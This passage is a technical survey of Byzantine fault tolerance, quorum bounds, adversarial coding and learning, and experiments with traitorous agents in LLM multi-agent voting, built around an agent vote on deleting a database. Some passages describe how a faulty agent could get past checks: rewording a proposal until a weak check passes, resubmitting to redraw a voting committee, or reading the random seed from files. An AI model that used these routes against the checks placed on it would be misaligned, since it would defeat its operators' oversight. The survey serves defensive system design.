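For n = 4 and f = 1, a quorum is three votes. Any two quorums share at least two copies, at most one of which is faulty. With only three copies, a quorum could have at most two votes, and two quorums might share only the faulty copy. For n = 7 and f = 2, a quorum is five votes, and any two quorums share at least three copies. With only six copies, a quorum could have at most four votes, and two quorums might share only the two faulty copies. Five copies, with a quorum of four, still tolerate only one faulty copy.

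Pease and colleagues used this overlap in 1980. In their general protocol, a processor accepts a value once more than (n + f)/2 processors consistently support it, because any two groups of that size share more than f members.

Because of the first requirement, slow networks need more copies. A copy that has heard from n − f others can't wait for the rest, because they may be faulty and never answer. But they may instead be honest and slow, in which case all f faulty copies are among those that did answer.

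Signatures don't solve this problem. Suppose that A and B are honest, C is faulty and the connection between A and B is slow. Each honest copy has to be able to act on two votes, since the third might never arrive. A votes "delete" and B votes "keep". C sends a signed "delete" to A and a signed "keep" to B, so each has two matching votes and acts on them. When A and B compare the signed votes, they can prove that C lied, but A has already deleted its data.

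### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned these ideas into a protocol, PBFT, that was fast enough for real services on networks like the Internet. It is designed to make several copies of a service carry out the same requests in the same order. Order matters because deleting an archive before copying it to a new server leaves nothing to copy.

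One of the 3f + 1 copies acts as the primary. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. A client sends a request to the primary, which gives it a sequence number and announces it to the other copies.
2. Each copy that accepts the announcement sends a "prepare" message to all the others. A copy is prepared when it holds the announcement and 2f matching messages from different copies. Together with the primary, that makes 2f + 1 supporters.
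3. Each prepared copy sends a "commit" message. A copy that has 2f + 1 matching commits, including its own, carries out the request when its turn comes.
4. Each copy sends its result to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 copies have returned it.

After the second step, no other request can get the same number under this primary, because any two sets of 2f + 1 copies share at least one honest copy. The third step preserves the decision if the primary fails and another copy takes over. By the time a copy carries out the request, at least f + 1 honest copies have completed the second step. Any 2f + 1 copies that take part in the handover include at least one of them, so the new primary receives evidence of the request's number.

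The client needs fewer matching messages than the copies do because it is only checking a result. If f + 1 copies return the same answer, at least one of them is not faulty. For n = 4, the copies need three votes to fix the order, and the client needs two matching answers to accept the result. For n = 7, the copies need five votes and the client needs three answers.

PBFT relies on message timing for liveness, the property that the system eventually reaches a decision, but not for keeping honest copies consistent. An attacker who delays messages can stop the service for as long as the attack lasts, but can't make honest copies carry out conflicting orders. Some dependence on timing is unavoidable, since an earlier impossibility result rules out guaranteed consensus when messages can take arbitrarily long.

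The slowdown from replication turned out to be modest. Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system that was 3% slower than a standard, unreplicated one. In a longer version published in 2002, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, they tested groups of four and seven copies, which ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than unreplicated systems in production use. They also added regular recovery of every copy, even when nobody suspects a fault. The limit of f faulty copies then applies to each short window, which can be a few minutes, instead of the system's whole lifetime.

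Whether the number of faulty copies stays within the protocol's limit depends on how the copies are built and run, which the protocol doesn't control. The 1999 paper assumes that copies fail independently, and recommends giving them different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators so that the assumption is plausible even when there is an attacker. The 2002 version adds that replication has little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, and that it can't mask a software error that occurs in every copy at once.

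### Which bound applies to which job

A vote among agents needs 3f + 1 copies only when the copies have to agree among themselves. If all copies send their answers to one trusted counter, there is only one count, so two quorums can't reach different decisions. The counter needs f + 1 matching answers, so that at least one comes from an honest copy, and it must be able to get them even when f of the n copies are silent. That gives f + 1 ≤ n − f, or n ≥ 2f + 1.

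| Job | Copies needed to tolerate f Byzantine ones | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted voter compares the outputs of deterministic copies | 2f + 1 | The honest copies' matching outputs form a majority |
| Copies reach agreement without signatures | 3f + 1 | A faulty copy can lie about what others sent |
| Copies reach agreement when message delays are unbounded for a time, even with signatures | 3f + 1 | A silent copy may be honest but slow |
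| Copies take a majority vote with signatures and a known limit on delays | 2f + 1 | Everyone gets the same list, but honest votes must outnumber faulty ones |
| One copy broadcasts a value with signatures and a known limit on delays | f + 2 | Conflicting signed orders expose a faulty sender |

The last row means that signed broadcast works with any number of traitors. With fewer than f + 2 generals, there might not be two loyal ones left to agree. Suppose a traitorous commander sends one lieutenant a signed order to attack and the other a signed order to retreat. The lieutenants exchange orders, so each has both. They know the commander is a traitor because nobody else could have produced his signature. They then use the same fixed rule to choose an order. In his notes, Lamport gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed with signatures. That figure fits a majority vote, where a shared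 list is of little use if most of its entries come from faulty copies.

The cause of the faults determines how strong the signatures must be. Against random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues propose multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a power of two. A broken circuit would produce a valid signature only by luck. Lamport later complained that engineers ruled out signatures as needing too many resources because they were thinking of cryptographic ones. Agents that can run commands and read files do need cryptographic signatures, though, and each copy's key must be stored where the other copies can't read it.

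The five copies voting on the deletion can tolerate two Byzantine copies with a trusted counter (f = 2), but only one without a trusted counter on an unreliable network (f = 1). Removing the counter only makes sense if doing so removes a real point of failure. If a single program holds the password for the storage account, the company has to trust that program anyway, so it can let the same program count the votes.

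A system can tolerate Byzantine faults without running 3f + 1 copies of every component. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin et al., 2003) splits the work between two groups of machines. A group of 3f + 1 machines orders requests and certifies the results, and a group of 2g + 1 machines executes the requests, where f and g are the numbers of faulty machines allowed in each group. The ordering machines run generic software, so the expensive, application-specific part needs only 2g + 1 copies. With agents, the expensive part would be the model calls. Four small ordering programs and three models would tolerate one faulty member in each group.

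*ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2011) further reduces the number of execution copies, normally to f + 1, and starts more only after a failure. To guard against one faulty model, a company could run two and call a third only when they disagree.

However, extra copies make it harder to keep data confidential. Yin and colleagues point out that each additional copy gives an attacker another chance to find one with an exploitable bug, and one such copy is enough to leak the data. Their design places a row of filtering machines between the two groups to block replies that lack enough support. With these filters, their prototype was 16% slower on a file-system benchmark than an earlier Byzantine fault-tolerant system.

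### Byzantine faults without malice

Ordinary hardware can also produce Byzantine faults, although the talk of traitors suggests that they are attacks. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues wrote *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003) for practitioners who doubted that hardware fails this way, and described real failures. According to a synopsis by RVS, one series of incidents in the digital control system of a major fly-by-wire airliner almost got the whole type grounded.

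The space shuttle had four main computers that received data through shared relay units. NASA's *Test Stories* describes a failure on 13 May 2008, while a shuttle was loading fuel. One computer disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later a second one disagreed with all the rest. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also began to disagree, so no two computers agreed. None of the computers was faulty, but a cracked diode in one relay unit was shortening some of the electrical pulses on the data line. The four receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, and as the crack widened, one after another stopped registering the shortened pulses.

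The relay unit acted as the traitorous commander because different receivers read its one signal differently. NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate such a fault, but that the software for handling disagreements had the wrong design, so the redundancy didn't help.

In one experiment, researchers bombarded a communication chip for cars and aircraft with heavy ions, which flipped random bits in its memory. In some cases, the chip then transmitted slightly too early. Receivers with fast clocks accepted the message and those with slow clocks rejected it. A mechanism meant to keep all chips in agreement then stopped the two groups from communicating. In several runs, the faulty chip kept dividing the others until the whole system failed. Random bit flips had caused a Byzantine fault, so engineers can't assume that a simple majority vote will contain a fault just because its cause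 is random.

Components can disagree even when none of them is broken. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers while landing at Taipei and stopped with ten metres of runway left. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the failure to the Byzantine generals problem. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. In a forum post, *A real-world Byzantine failure*, Daniels explains that the channels weren't synchronised closely enough, so they read different input values and disagreed. Lamport and colleagues had described this possibility in 1982, using the example of two processors that read a clock while it is advancing.

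Agents can run into the same problem. If five copies open the access log a few minutes apart and somebody queries the database in between, some copies see that query and others don't. A program that takes one snapshot of the evidence and gives it to every copy removes this source of disagreement, though all five then depend on that program.

### Agreement, truth and deterministic copies

An input can be false even when every copy receives the same one. If the inventory wrongly lists the database as retired, the five copies can agree on that entry and delete the database. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty sensor may provide meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals problem only ensures that all processors use those same values. For important inputs, they recommend several separate sensors.

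PBFT has the same limitation, because it makes the copies of a service agree on the order of requests but doesn't check whether a request is wise. If an agent is the client and sends a request to delete a database, all the honest copies of the storage service will carry it out at the same point in the sequence. Castro and Liskov therefore add access control, which blocks clients from operations they have no right to perform. Access control can't stop an agent that has permission to delete the database but does so for a bad reason.

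Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can't cause a bad decision under majority voting, because they can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither choice could be called bad. This argument is less convincing when one choice is irreversible. If two honest copies vote to keep the database and two vote to delete it, a single faulty vote for deletion can cause a permanent loss. With a trusted counter, the company could require four votes out of five to delete and keep the database otherwise. Two faulty copies could then block a useful deletion, but the only harm would be wasted storage space.

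The theorems also assume that all honest copies produce the same output from the same input. Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting relies on this, and Castro and Liskov require every operation to be deterministic. In *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*, Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016) describe the requirement as inherent in the established approach to replication and distinguish three models for services that don't meet it.

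The quorum size guarantees liveness only if the honest copies vote alike, and language models that sample their answers don't meet this condition. Suppose four copies need three matching votes to decide a yes-or-no question, and each copy is independently right 90% of the time. Even with no Byzantine copy, they split two to two about 5% of the time and reach no decision. If one copy is silent, the other three must all agree, and about 27% of the time they don't.

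Asking the models again until enough votes match creates another problem, because the overlap argument relies on each honest copy voting only once. If a copy samples a new answer each time another copy asks for its vote, it may send "delete" to one and "keep" to another without any fault in the Byzantine sense. An ordinary program can prevent this by sampling the model once, recording the vote and sending that same vote to every other copy. A new vote then needs a new round, with rules for what carries over from the old one.

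Making the models deterministic would restore matching outputs, but identical deterministic models also make identical mistakes. Byzantine fault tolerance needs copies that fail independently but give the same answer when they work. Separately written programs can meet both requirements if a specification defines the correct output for each input. No such specification exists for deciding whether a company still needs a database. Two copies can read the same evidence carefully and reach different conclusions, and a copy that follows the protocol exactly can still cast a wrong vote, even though it isn't included in f.

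## How much error can be tolerated when it is random and when it is chosen

Random and chosen faults can be compared directly in error-correcting codes, machine learning and circuits, because researchers have studied both kinds on the same problem. Comparing von Neumann's thresholds with the 3f + 1 bound doesn't show how much harder chosen faults are to tolerate, because the thresholds are about circuits and the bound is about agreement. An adversary can usually cause a failure with far fewer faults than it would take at random, mainly because the adversary can put them all where they do the most damage.

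### Flipped bits

A binary code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip on the way. The code's rate is the length of the original message divided by the number of bits sent. Sending every bit three times, for example, gives a rate of 1/3.

Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, contrast two classic models of noise. In Claude Shannon's model, each bit flips independently with probability p. Reliable transmission is possible for any p below 1/2, at rates up to 1 − H(p), where

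H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

In Richard Hamming's model, an adversary can flip any bits they like, up to a fraction p of the total. The best achievable rate is much lower than with random flips, and when p is 1/4 or more, it approaches zero as messages get longer. If a quarter of the bits flip at random, a code can still have a rate of about 19%.

The limit of 1/4 comes from how far apart codewords, the strings of bits that stand for messages, can be. If an adversary flips half of the positions where two codewords differ, the resulting string is equally far from both, and the receiver can't tell which one the sender transmitted. To rule this out when the adversary can flip a fraction p of all positions, every pair of codewords must differ in more than a fraction 2p of their positions.

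If an adversary can flip a fraction p of the bits, every two codewords must differ in more than a fraction 2p of positions to remain distinguishable. A large set of codewords can't meet this requirement if p is 1/4 or more. If k out of M codewords have a 1 in some position, then k(M − k) pairs differ there. This is at most M²/4 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so an average pair differs in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of all positions. This limit is every position for two codewords, two thirds for four, and barely more than half for a large number. An adversary who can flip a quarter of the bits can therefore always confuse some pair in a large set. *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (2023) attributes this limit on p to the Plotkin bound, and adds that with enough feedback from the receiver to the sender, the rate can stay positive for any fraction below 1/3.

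The receiver can also do better with list decoding, in which the decoder returns a short list of messages that must include the right one. List-decodable codes exist with rates close to 1 − H(p), even when an adversary chooses the flips. If the sender signs the message before encoding it, the receiver can pick the one on the list that has a valid signature.

Assuming that bits flip independently is risky even when nobody is attacking. Guruswami and Smith note that some codes that reach Shannon's limit "fail miserably" when errors come in long bursts.

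### Corrupted training examples

In the standard theory of learning from examples, a learner sees labelled cases and must find a rule that gets less than a fraction ε of new cases wrong. It must succeed with high probability, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that this must hold for any distribution of cases.

Suppose the company trains a classifier to label databases "needed" or "retired", and each training label is flipped with probability η, independently. A rule with a true error rate of R then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

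R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R

As long as the noise rate η is below 1/2, the rule with the lowest true error still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, so the learner can find it by counting disagreements. Noise multiplies the differences in expected disagreement between rules by 1 − 2η, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that factor. Labels that are wrong 40% of the time therefore require about 25 times as many examples as clean ones.

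Learners can tolerate much less malicious noise than random noise. In the model that Kearns and Li analysed, an adversary can replace each example with probability β, choosing both the case and its label. They proved that learning to a target error of ε is impossible in general once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99% for a target error of 1%.

To see why, suppose tax archives make up a fraction ε of all databases, and two candidate rules differ only on tax archives. Honest examples of tax archives arrive at a rate of (1 − β)ε. The adversary replaces examples at a rate of β, each time with a wrongly labelled tax archive. When β = ε/(1 + ε), the two rates are equal, so half of the tax archives carry each label whichever rule is true. Like the lieutenants facing a traitor, the learner can't tell which of two situations it is in and can only guess. A wrong guess gives an error rate of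 ε, and more data doesn't help. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls this style of proof the method of induced distributions.

The adversary's main advantage here is choosing the case rather than the label. Diochnos shows that if chance selects the examples and the adversary can only change their labels, learning needs no more examples than it does under random label noise. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (2007) uses a similar model for circuits, in which faults strike gates at random and an adversary decides which faults cause a wrong output. The earlier calculations for voting panels also assumed that errors occur at random but have the worst possible effect.

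### Faulty gates

Von Neumann's circuits survive random faults in a fixed share of their gates, but no circuit survives even one arbitrary fault if an adversary chooses where it occurs. Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues point out in *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (2022) that the adversary can flip the result of the output gate. To get positive results, researchers had to limit what a faulty gate can do or relax what counts as success.

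*On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* (Kleitman, Leighton and Ma, 1997) limits what a faulty gate can do. In its short-circuit model, a faulty gate outputs one of its own inputs, so an AND gate can behave like an OR gate, but a gate whose inputs are both 1 still outputs 1. The circuit must give the right answer on every input, whichever k gates the adversary short-circuits. The paper proves that tolerating k such faults takes at least about k · log k / log log k gates, so the tolerable share of faulty gates shrinks as k grows.

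Later work assumes a limit on the share of faulty gates on each path from an input to the output. Kalai, Lewko and Rao, in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, explain the idea with the AND of two bits, x and y. In a tree of AND gates five levels deep, with 31 gates and 32 inputs, the route from the output to each input has five left or right turns. An input receives x if most of the turns on its route are left, and y otherwise.

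Suppose x = 0 and y = 1, and the adversary has short-circuited at most two gates on each path. Consider the route that starts at the output, turns left at every working gate, and follows the input that each faulty gate passes on. At least three of its five turns are left, so it ends at a copy of x. Every gate along the route passes this 0 on, so the output is correctly 0. The tree still works if the adversary short-circuits all 24 gates in the two levels nearest the inputs.

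Formulas that mix AND and OR gates tolerate less error. Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues proved in *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (2018) that these formulas can tolerate faults in at most one fifth of the gates on each path, unless they are allowed to grow exponentially.

Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* describes joint work with Szegedy in which faulty gates can do anything, but the circuit only has to compute a "loose version" of the function. The adversary picks a small constant fraction of the gates at each level to be faulty. In the last few levels, that fraction comes to less than one gate, so those levels are in effect reliable. For one of the two answers, the circuit must always be right, but for the other it only has to be right when all similar inputs have the same answer. For example, if a deletion needs 60 votes out of 100, a loose counter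 might always output "keep" below 60 votes but output "delete" reliably only when the count is well above 60.

In *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs*, Anshu, Golowich and colleagues (2026) allow arbitrary faults in any circuit, but the input must already be encoded in an error-correcting code and the output only has to be close to the right codeword. They explain that von Neumann's method of copying each bit is weak against an adversary, who can attack all the copies of a single bit. Step-by-step voting has the same weakness. With eleven votes per step and random errors in 10% of the votes, 97% of 100-step tasks succeed. An adversary can ruin any of these tasks by changing six votes at one step, about 0.5% of the task's 1,100 votes. Anshu and colleagues avoid this weakness by encoding all the bits jointly, so that no small group of physical bits holds any one of them.

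| What the adversary may do | What counts as success | Cost for a circuit of s gates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-circuit any k gates | Exact answer | About k · s + k^1.58 gates | Kleitman and colleagues |
| Short-circuit just under 1/5 of the gates on each path | Exact answer, for formulas | Polynomial in s | Braverman and colleagues |
| Short-circuit 1/51 of the gates on each path | Exact answer, for any circuit | About s^(log s) | Efremenko and colleagues |
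| Corrupt a small fraction of the gates at each level | Loose version | Proportional to the number of inputs, for functions that only count 1s | Gál |
| Corrupt almost a constant fraction of the bits at each time step | Output close to the right codeword | Slightly more than proportional to the number of bits, with a slower computation | Anshu and colleagues |

### The weakest check

Agents' work has the same problem wherever some checks are better than others. Suppose a task has 100 steps with a check after each. Ninety-nine of the checks catch 99.9% of errors, and one catches only 50%. If a single error occurs at a random step, it slips through with probability

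(99 × 0.001 + 0.5) / 100 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. An adversary who knows the checks puts the error at the weak one, where it slips through 50% of the time. If failed attempts have no consequences, three attempts succeed with probability 87.5%.

The two assumptions also lead to different priorities for improvement:

| Change | Error at a random step | Error at the weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60% | 50% |
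| The 99 strong checks catch 99.99% | 0.51% | 50% |
| The weak check catches 99% | 0.11% | 1% |

The overall catch rate in random testing would not show how exposed the system is. If testers inserted 1,000 errors at random steps, the checks would miss about six and appear to catch 99.4% of errors. About five of the six would be at the weak step, so the testers could find the problem by looking at where the missed errors occurred as well as counting them.

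Errors can concentrate at a weak check even when no agent is malicious. If an agent rewords a mistaken proposal until it passes, and each version has an independent chance of passing, the agent needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get past a strong check but two to get past the weak one.

### The chance of more than f faults

Byzantine protocols protect against faults at the worst possible place, but whether at most f copies are faulty is itself a matter of probability. Take four copies, which tolerate one Byzantine fault. If each copy is faulty with probability 10%, independently, then two or more are faulty with probability

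1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.052

If each copy is independently faulty 10% of the time, a group of four copies that tolerates f = 1 fault will exceed that limit 5.2% of the time, and the protocol's guarantee won't apply. With seven copies and f = 2 this falls to 2.6%, and with ten copies and f = 3 to 1.3%. But if each copy is faulty 40% of the time, the figures for four, seven and ten copies are 52%, 58% and 62%. Because f is always just under a third of n, large groups help only if the fault rate is below one third.

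*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) argues that consensus protocols, which keep several machines in agreement, should state their guarantees as probabilities, as storage services already do when they promise, for example, 99.99% availability. Raft, a widely used protocol for machines that only crash, keeps three machines consistent and makes progress as long as no more than one fails. If each machine fails with probability 1%, Raft therefore does both only 99.97% of the time. Nine machines that each fail with probability 8% achieve the same 99.97%, and would cost about a third as much in total if each machine cost a tenth as much.

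Counting only f can also hide useful differences. Four and five copies both tolerate one Byzantine fault, so the fifth appears to be wasted. Frank and colleagues calculated the following probabilities for PBFT with a 1% fault rate per copy:

| Copies | Quorum | Honest copies stay consistent | Decisions continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |

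With five copies, any two quorums share at least three members, so it takes three Byzantine copies to make the honest ones disagree. But two silent copies are enough to block a decision. Five copies are therefore more consistent than seven but stall more often, which is probably a good trade for an irreversible deletion.

Frank and colleagues also show how much it matters which machines fail. Suppose a cluster of 100 machines stores each new record on ten of them, and each machine fails independently with probability 10%. At least ten machines will fail about half the time, but the probability that all ten holding the latest record fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. An attacker who can disable any ten machines would choose those ten.

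These calculations assume that machines fail independently. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that real failures cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and they call modelling these correlated failures an open challenge. If a bad update has a 0.1% chance of disabling every machine at once, no number of machines can make the system more than 99.9% reliable. Frank and colleagues also suggest assigning trusted organisations a lower probability of malicious behaviour, which is hard to justify when an adversary can wait until the organisation is trusted before acting.

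### Using randomness against an adversary

A designer who can't put a probability on the adversary's behaviour can still make random choices of their own, and those have known probabilities. Richard Lipton used this idea in 1994 to make chosen bit flips behave like random ones. *On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* (2019) gives the procedure:

1. The sender and receiver share two secrets: a random reordering of the bit positions and a random string of bits, called the mask.
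2. The sender encodes the message with a code designed for random flips, reorders the bits, and flips every bit where the mask has a 1.
3. The adversary flips some of the transmitted bits.
4. The receiver removes the mask, restores the original order and decodes the message.

Whichever positions the adversary picks, the flips end up at random positions in the original codeword. The mask hides the reordering, which the transmitted bits could otherwise reveal. For instance, an adversary who knew that the codeword contained a single 1 could see where that bit had gone. With the mask, every transmitted string is equally likely. The sender can then tolerate chosen flips in 30% of the bits, above the usual limit of 1/4, at a rate of up to about 12%.

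Sharing such long secrets is inconvenient. According to Guruswami and Smith, Lipton showed that a short secret seed for a pseudorandom generator is enough if the adversary has limited computing power. Guruswami and Smith also found that the sender's own random choices are enough, without a shared secret, if the adversary must choose the flips without seeing the transmitted word.

If the 100 checks are interchangeable, the company can protect the weak one in the same way, by assigning the checks to steps in a secret random draw. An error at any step then goes undetected about 0.6% of the time, even if the adversary knows that one of the checks is weak. This doesn't work if the check is weak because the step itself is hard to check.

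Random committees apply the idea to voting. Suppose the company has a pool of 100 copies and an adversary controls 20 of them. If the same eleven copies vote on every deletion, the adversary only needs six of those eleven to win every vote. If a program instead draws eleven copies at random after the adversary has chosen the 20, the probability that at least six of the eleven are faulty is

Σ (from i = 6 to 11) C(20, i) · C(80, 11 − i) / C(100, 11) ≈ 0.0075

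or 0.75%. For a committee of 21, the probability of a faulty majority is about 0.015%. The faulty copies may collude as much as they like, because the calculation only uses the randomness of the draw. It does assume that the honest copies vote correctly, and that the adversary controls no more than 20 copies, which a planted note that all 100 read could make false.

The risk also grows with the number of decisions when each one has a new committee. Over 100 decisions, the probability of at least one faulty majority is about 53% with committees of 11 and 1.5% with committees of 21.

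All of these methods work only if the adversary can't see the draw in time to react and can't influence it. *Locally Decodable Codes with Randomized Encoding* (2020) states the first half of this condition for codes, where chosen errors become random only if the adversary doesn't know the randomness. An adversary who learns before the vote which eleven copies are on the committee, and can still compromise copies, needs to compromise only six. Algorand, a blockchain system, draws its committees with verifiable random functions. Each participant uses a secret key to find out whether they are on the committee, and can prove it when they vote, so outsiders can't predict the members.

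An adversary who can redraw the committee until a majority of its eleven members are faulty would need about 133 draws on average. An agent that can withdraw and resubmit a proposal can do this unless the program keeps the same committee for that proposal, even when it is reworded. An agent that can read the program's files may also find the random seed, so the seed has to be stored where none of the copies can access it.

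## Experiments with Byzantine faults among language-model agents

The Byzantine bounds assume that every honest part carries out the protocol exactly. Language models don't do this reliably, so much depends on whether the models themselves or an ordinary program runs the protocol. In a prompted design, each model reads the rules in its prompt and decides what to propose, which agents to believe and when to stop. In an enforced design, the models only supply answers or scores, and the program counts and filters them and decides when the group has finished.

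In a prompted design, the five copies in the deletion example would discuss the database until they thought they agreed. In an enforced design, a program would collect their votes and apply a threshold. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes an enforced design for multi-round discussions. Its program can hold back an answer until enough agents give equivalent answers and the result has held for a set number of rounds. In one example, two agents agree on 17 in the first round, but the majority moves to 13 in the second, so the program restarts its count of rounds.

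### Agreement by prompt alone

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested a prompted design on a simple task. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. Each round, every agent sends the others a proposed number with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid agreement only if all honest agents end up with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

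The team first ran 600 games without any traitors, in groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The agents ran on two small models, and the larger, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of games, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Groups of 4 reached valid agreement in 46.6% of games, and groups of 16 did so in 33.3%.

If all agents announced their starting numbers and an ordinary program picked the lowest, they would reach a valid agreement after one round every time. The models had all the information they needed but often failed to agree on one number.

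Warning agents that there might be traitors made valid agreement less common even in games that had no traitors. Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement in 75.4% of games without the warning and 59.1% with it. Groups also took about half as long to converge without the warning.

The team then added one to four traitors to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one traitor greatly reduced the success rate. Most failures were deadlocks, in which the game ran out of time, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. The groups with one, two or three traitors had 9, 10 or 11 members and so satisfied n ≥ 3f + 1, which means a suitable program could have guaranteed agreement. Only the group of twelve, with four traitors, failed to satisfy this condition.

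The instructions probably explain some of the deadlocks. The traitors were told to prevent agreement and that a timeout counted as a win, so they had no reason to steer the group towards a particular wrong number. In the version with the warning, the honest agents' prompt included the rule that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", although it later required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took the first rule literally would never vote to stop while a traitor held out. The voting threshold also favoured the traitors, because if four of them voted to continue, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

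The experiment covers only two small models from one family, and stronger models might do much better. It also tests a single attack strategy. Berdoz and colleagues ran each configuration 25 times, so a measured success rate of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. The traitors couldn't equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages. Since all agents saw the same messages, they faced an easier problem than the Byzantine generals do, but they still often failed.

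### One faulty worker in a team

Many multi-agent systems divide a job among their agents instead of having them vote on it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted one faulty agent in each of six such systems. They measured the effect on code generation, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, using 100-point scales. Performance fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5 points in flat ones, where all agents talk to each other. It fell by only 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others that also talk among themselves.

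Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same subtask. The comparison therefore partly measures the effect of redundancy. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the one that wrote the code, while in one of the hierarchical systems it was one of two agents debating before a judge.

The study also shows that it is difficult to make an agent reliably faulty. One method rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. On GPT-3.5, such agents gradually lost track of this task because other agents kept asking them to correct their errors. GPT-4o followed the harmful instructions more faithfully, and the average damage rose from 11.4 to 18.2 points. The other method intercepted an agent's messages and used a model to corrupt a fifth of their lines or sentences, which gave better control over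 the number of errors. An experiment that relies on instructions alone may underestimate the damage if the faulty agents stop following them.

The first countermeasure was to add an agent that reviewed and corrected messages, and the second was to tell every agent that it could challenge the messages it received. Together, they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems.

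### Filters around the models

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses a similar number game to compare a prompted design with a partly enforced one. Fifteen honest agents, running on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. They saw only the previous round's proposals, and the game ended after a fixed number of rounds, so they couldn't deadlock over when to stop. They succeeded if they all held the same number at the end, whichever number it was.

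In the enforced version, a program sorts the proposals and removes the B highest and B lowest, where B is the number of traitors, before passing the rest to the model. With one traitor and the proposals 2, 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 and 49, the model receives only the middle five. It then chooses its next number as before.

| Temperature | Traitors | Agreement by prompt alone | Agreement with the filter |
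|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each percentage comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little, but the filter's advantage is large at every temperature. With fifteen honest agents, the classical bound allows up to seven traitors, so a suitable algorithm could have guaranteed agreement in every case in the table where the prompted groups failed. With six traitors, the prompted groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

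The filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% even with no traitors present, when Anand and Pappas set it to remove six numbers from each end. With fifteen agents, that setting leaves only two or three numbers from the middle of the range. All the agents then see nearly the same few numbers, which are already close together, so the models have much less left to coordinate.

The filter also kept working with more than seven traitors. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only means that some adversary could defeat any given algorithm. These traitors didn't know about the filter and had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes their proposals. Anand and Pappas point out that a traitor who proposes numbers inside the honest range could evade it. The classical convergence proof assumes that a fixed rule, such as averaging, chooses the next number after filtering.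 Here a language model chooses it, so the proof doesn't apply and the evidence is purely experimental.

When each agent can talk to only some of the others, the number of traitors the group can tolerate also depends on the network. Anand and Pappas checked every relevant way of dividing up one such network and found that it met the classical condition for tolerating up to four traitors. Within that limit, the prompted agents already performed well because the network was dense, and the filter added little.

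### Six faulty agents out of seven

Answers to questions can't be sorted to remove the highest and lowest values, as numbers can. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence instead. Each agent gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then selects the answer with the highest average confidence. The paper reports 100% accuracy with six Byzantine agents out of seven, although the classical bound allows only two.

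The result doesn't contradict the bound, because the experiment tested something else:

| | The 3f + 1 bound | The experiment by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success | All honest copies reach the same decision, which is the sender's if the sender is honest | The group's answer matches the answer key |
| Faulty copies | Do anything, including lie and collude | Run on a weaker model and try to answer correctly |
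| Confidence | Could be false | Stated as honestly as the model can, or read from its internal activations |
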